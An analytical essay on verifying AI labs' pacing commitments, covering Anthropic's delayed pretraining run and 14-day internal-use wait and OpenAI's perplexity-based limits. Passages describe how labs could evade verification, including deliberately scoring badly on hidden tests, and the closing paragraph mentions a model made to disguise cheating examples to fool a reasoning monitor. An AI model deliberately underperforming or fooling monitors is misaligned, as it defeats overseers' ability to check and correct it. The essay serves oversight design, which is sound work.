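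Anthropic's draft prospectus gave rivals little reason to expect a slowdown. In it, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. In the public filing of 26 October, it told investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Thezvi read the whole filing as meaning that Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators by itself and do the rest only if the industry did.

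But in the same filing's risk factors, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a training run. The software blog Tech Trenches quotes the passage, and a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, confirms its substance. Amodei gave a fuller account in an essay five weeks later, which The Straits Times summarises in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

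| | Filing, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic delayed | Pretraining of a new "frontier" base model | Pretraining of its next model |
| Length | "For more than a month" | At least six weeks |
| Dates | "Recently" | From November to January |
| Purpose | Protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Cause | Not among the quoted details | No incident, and no credible concern about one |
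| Cost | Could slow capability gains "relative to competitors" and delay revenue | Substantial, because leading American labs are often only months apart |

The two accounts are compatible, but they do not establish the same thing. NDTV's headline and opening sentence describe a halt in training. If Amodei was writing about the same delay, Anthropic had changed its plan without stopping a run, because on 26 October the run was not due to start until November. Alternatively, it may have already postponed the run once before the filing and then extended the delay. The published wording fits either history.

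The length of the delay is also uncertain. A run moved from 1 November to 31 January would start 13 weeks late, but one moved from 30 November to 11 January would start only six weeks late. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He did not say what progress would be enough, so an adjudicator could not tell whether Anthropic had started too soon.

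Alignment appears as a purpose only in the essay. Anthropic may have added that purpose in November, or its lawyers may have included only the purpose that mattered most to investors. The parties to a pact would need to know which explanation is right, because work to stop theft can finish while work on alignment is still going badly.

### Could anyone else have seen the dates?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that the dates still come only from Anthropic.

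Rivals could not have checked whether the run moved, but METR may be able to. Its embedded team started work at Anthropic on 15 October, before the run's planned start, with access that might have covered the training calendar. If METR looked at the calendar then and looks at the computing logs in January, it could say whether the run moved. METR has not announced that it will do this.

Anthropic rents computing capacity from two of its rivals, Google and SpaceXAI. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Pretraining keeps many thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so either provider might notice whether a very large job had begun in its data centres. But Anthropic could run the job in Amazon's data centres instead, and a provider would not know whether a large job was the delayed model or something else.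 Cloud customers also normally expect their provider not to share what it learns about their work with its own product teams. A pact could use this evidence only if Anthropic authorised the provider to give it to an adjudicator.

The release date of Anthropic's next model will give rivals weak evidence about whether the company started pretraining early. If pretraining took 60 days and started on 1 January, the base model (the model before RL) would be ready on about 2 March. If Anthropic sold a model with an entirely new base in February, it would probably have started early. But a lab that had started early could use the model internally and wait until spring to sell it. Anthropic could also release an improved version of an older base model in February, and rivals might mistake it for the new one and raise a false alarm.

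The security work may make outside checks harder. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, plans to move more research into similar environments, and is replacing outside software with its own. These measures should make theft harder, but they also leave fewer suppliers and employees able to notice and report an unannounced training run.

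To show that Anthropic had used the time well, Amodei said it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from RL, pretraining and the teams that run models for customers, and was moving more than 100 others. That second group is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September, though it includes some senior technical leaders. He also said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Outsiders can't judge that number without knowing how serious the issues were and how they were counted, since one team might count as a single issue what another counts as fifty.

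A repeated measurement would be more useful. Wang and Soni report that 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. If Anthropic published the same figure for a week in December, calculated the same way, readers could see whether computing power had moved to safety work along with the staff. They would still depend on Anthropic's decisions about what counted as safety.

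Rivals could most easily check the promises about sales. According to the Straits Times, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back the full internal deployment of one. Rivals can see only the release pause, and to check it they need a list of the models it covers, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches complains that the products customers pay for arrived on schedule while a training run that outsiders could not see was delayed.

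Tech Trenches also doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much, because its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. But the blog admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. If investors did think the delay was costly, it would be more believable, since a company has little reason to invent a delay that lowers its value.

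### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei's second essay also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, by preventing a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

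A rival can't check whether Anthropic kept this rule, because the two-week wait happens inside the lab before release and doesn't change how much computing the lab uses. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, two weeks without it would set Anthropic back about three days. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, three days of progress is about 0.1 points. The index's margin of error is several points, so outsiders couldn't tell from Anthropic's next model whether it had waited.

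An assessor with access to the lab could check the rule more easily than a pause in training. Anthropic could send METR a hash of the finished model on the day training ended, to mark the start of the 14 days, and then log every job that used the model. METR could read a random sample of those jobs after the 14 days. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's suggestion that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety, but it does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish such a log.

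The assessor would have three definitions to settle. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, so it could leave one out. It also decides when training ends. A copy saved the day before would be almost as capable as the finished model, and staff could use it for research before the restriction began. The hardest distinction is between safety research and capability research, because some work is both. Mathur reports that Anthropic is strengthening its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, but better environments and cleaner data usually make a model more capable too. If a new model spent its first fortnight repairing environments, Anthropic could truthfully call that alignment work even though it would also improve the next model.

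Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Tech Trenches applies the sentence to his own 14 days. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier labs, as part of legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. A government agency or a licensed outside body would do the testing, and regulators could block training, internal deployment or release. Rivals would then have an adjudicator, and every frontier lab would bear the same burden.

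Inspectors could check a longer wait more easily. If they do not trust the lab's logs and rely on unannounced visits at random times, on average every 30 days, the chance that at least one visit falls within a wait of t days is 1 − e^(−t/30). That is 37% for 14 days, 86% for 60 and 95% for 90.

But the temptation to break the rule would grow as well. With the same 20% speed-up, a lab that waited 60 to 90 days would lose 12 to 18 days of progress per model. New models might also arrive before the wait on the old ones had ended. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models 48 days later. If those dates are a fair guide to when training ended, a lab under a 60-day rule would have had to keep using an older model for capability research while two waits overlapped. Inspectors would need to know which model the lab used for each job on each day.

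Amodei has not published the text of a law for the wait, and rivals have had conflicting evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would have overridden some state rules, while the November essay treats federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. An Anthropic policy lead had said in October that the company would change the language on state law. Competitors can compare the published texts, but they cannot see which version Anthropic's lobbyists argue for in private.

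### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI's proposed limit is based on test scores rather than dates. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that labs should measure how well their base models predict text and agree not to pass certain scores until they can monitor such models better. He thinks other tests will keep losing their usefulness, while progress in prediction will remain informative. He also warns that as soon as 2027, AI systems could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining, faster than monitoring improves.

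OpenAI publishes the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative log-probability that a model gave to each token that came next. Raising e to minus this number gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model assigned to the right token. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports most of the published log values.

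| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematics results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Next range in which OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

These differences look small for such a large change in ability. Pachocki says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that OpenAI may not be testing for those abilities today. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, since nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that score.

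The figures gave rivals information they could not easily have got otherwise. thezvi notes from the graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same, that scores began improving again with GPT-5.3, and that OpenAI has an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

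All of this depends on OpenAI's measurements on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes that code as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Outsiders cannot easily avoid relying on these measurements by testing the models on other text through the API, since customers use models that have had later training and providers limit the probabilities they reveal. OpenAI also admits that the amount of test data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts that but thinks it possible.

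### Why two labs' scores may not be comparable

Labs train on different mixtures of data, so a model trained heavily on code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage because their training data could include other code by the same engineers, written with the same habits.

Labs also use different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens, and an average per token depends on the number of tokens. Suppose Lab A's tokenizer cuts a test file into 250 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, where lower is better. Lab B's tokenizer cuts the same file into 300 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.70. A's model predicted the file better despite its higher average, because its total for the file is 250 × 0.80 = 200 and B's is 300 × 0.70 = 210. A limit of 0.75 per token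 would have stopped only B's model, even though it was the weaker one.

A lab could exploit this by retraining with longer tokens. If A did so, and the file became 200 tokens but A predicted it exactly as well as before, A's log-perplexity would rise to 1.00. A would move away from the limit without becoming less capable.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring bits per byte instead:

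bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2).

That gives 0.289 for lab A and 0.303 for lab B, which puts them in the right order whatever tokens they use. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons even between its own models. thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

Microsoft has already compared one of its models with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it ran MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. But Suleyman described its access to the test set as a special case, and Microsoft ran the test itself. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more general objection from Google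 DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and does not correspond to any task people care about. The gains it misses can be very large. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, so a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 could have permitted nearly three years of progress, including the whole shift to reasoning models.

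The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Text is never completely predictable, so the score cannot reach zero. As it approaches its minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so a series of limits set at equal steps would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over the cap on training compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A better training method can improve a model without exceeding a compute cap, but it also lowers the model's perplexity, so a perplexity limit would still constrain it. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish theirs.

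Anthropic has not published its scores, and its silence is hard to interpret. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report on the company contains equivalent figures, though he has no inside knowledge. thezvi thinks the scores should be public but sees a legal reason for delay. Anthropic is in the quiet period after its share offering until 14 December, and investors could ask why an important number was missing from the prospectus. After that date, continued silence will be somewhat stronger evidence that Anthropic does not want to be compared.

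### What would make the score provable?

Labs would need a common test set that none of them had seen. It could combine code, prose and mathematics from many sources, all written after the labs had collected their training data. Results could be reported in bits per byte. An outside body would hold the test set and replace it regularly.

The test is hidden to make it harder for a lab to score badly on purpose. On an ordinary benchmark, a lab that sees the questions can train on them to raise its score, but a lab that wants to continue training under a limit would prefer a worse one. If it knew the text, it could train its model to predict that text badly while leaving its other abilities intact. Hiding the text makes this difficult because the model has no way to recognise which text to fail on.

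The test would also need enough tokens. If the log-probability of the right token had a standard deviation of 1.5 across tokens, the 95% margin of error on the average of 10,000 independent tokens would be about 0.03 either way, which is wider than OpenAI's entire range of 0.68 to 0.70. About 86,000 tokens would reduce it to 0.01. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so a real test would need many more.

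An outside party would have to run the test, because a lab reporting its own results could add noise to the model's probabilities. The lab could also submit a weaker version of the model. The evaluator should load the weights onto machines it has checked, which brings back the problem of building a trusted cluster. It could also compare its result with the lab's training records. A pretraining program computes the loss at every step, so the lab would have to explain why a model that predicted its training text well did badly on similar new text.

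The score also has to be tied to the model the lab uses, or the lab could have a modest base model tested and build its products on a better one. Perplexity is measured on the base model, but employees and customers use the model after RL. The lab could submit a hash of the base model when the evaluator tests it, and keep a record of every later stage of training up to the version in use. An auditor could rerun random segments of the recorded training, as with other training logs.

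A pact would also need a rule on when to test, because a model's loss falls gradually during pretraining and a lab may pass the limit partway through a run. Testing only at release would find the breach months too late. The pact could require a weekly test of a saved copy once the lab's own forecast came close to the limit. With a limit of 0.70 and a margin of error of 0.01, the lab would have to stop for a check when its loss reached 0.71.

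Even with a verified score, the adjudicator would still have to decide when a lab may go further. Pachocki wants labs to wait for a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the programs that now check a model's private reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He has not set the first limit or a date. Whether a new monitor is good enough depends on how hard testers try to fool it, as Anthropic found when it had Mythos Preview disguise examples of cheating. A pact would have to specify who tries to fool the monitor, how many attempts they make and what share it must catch.
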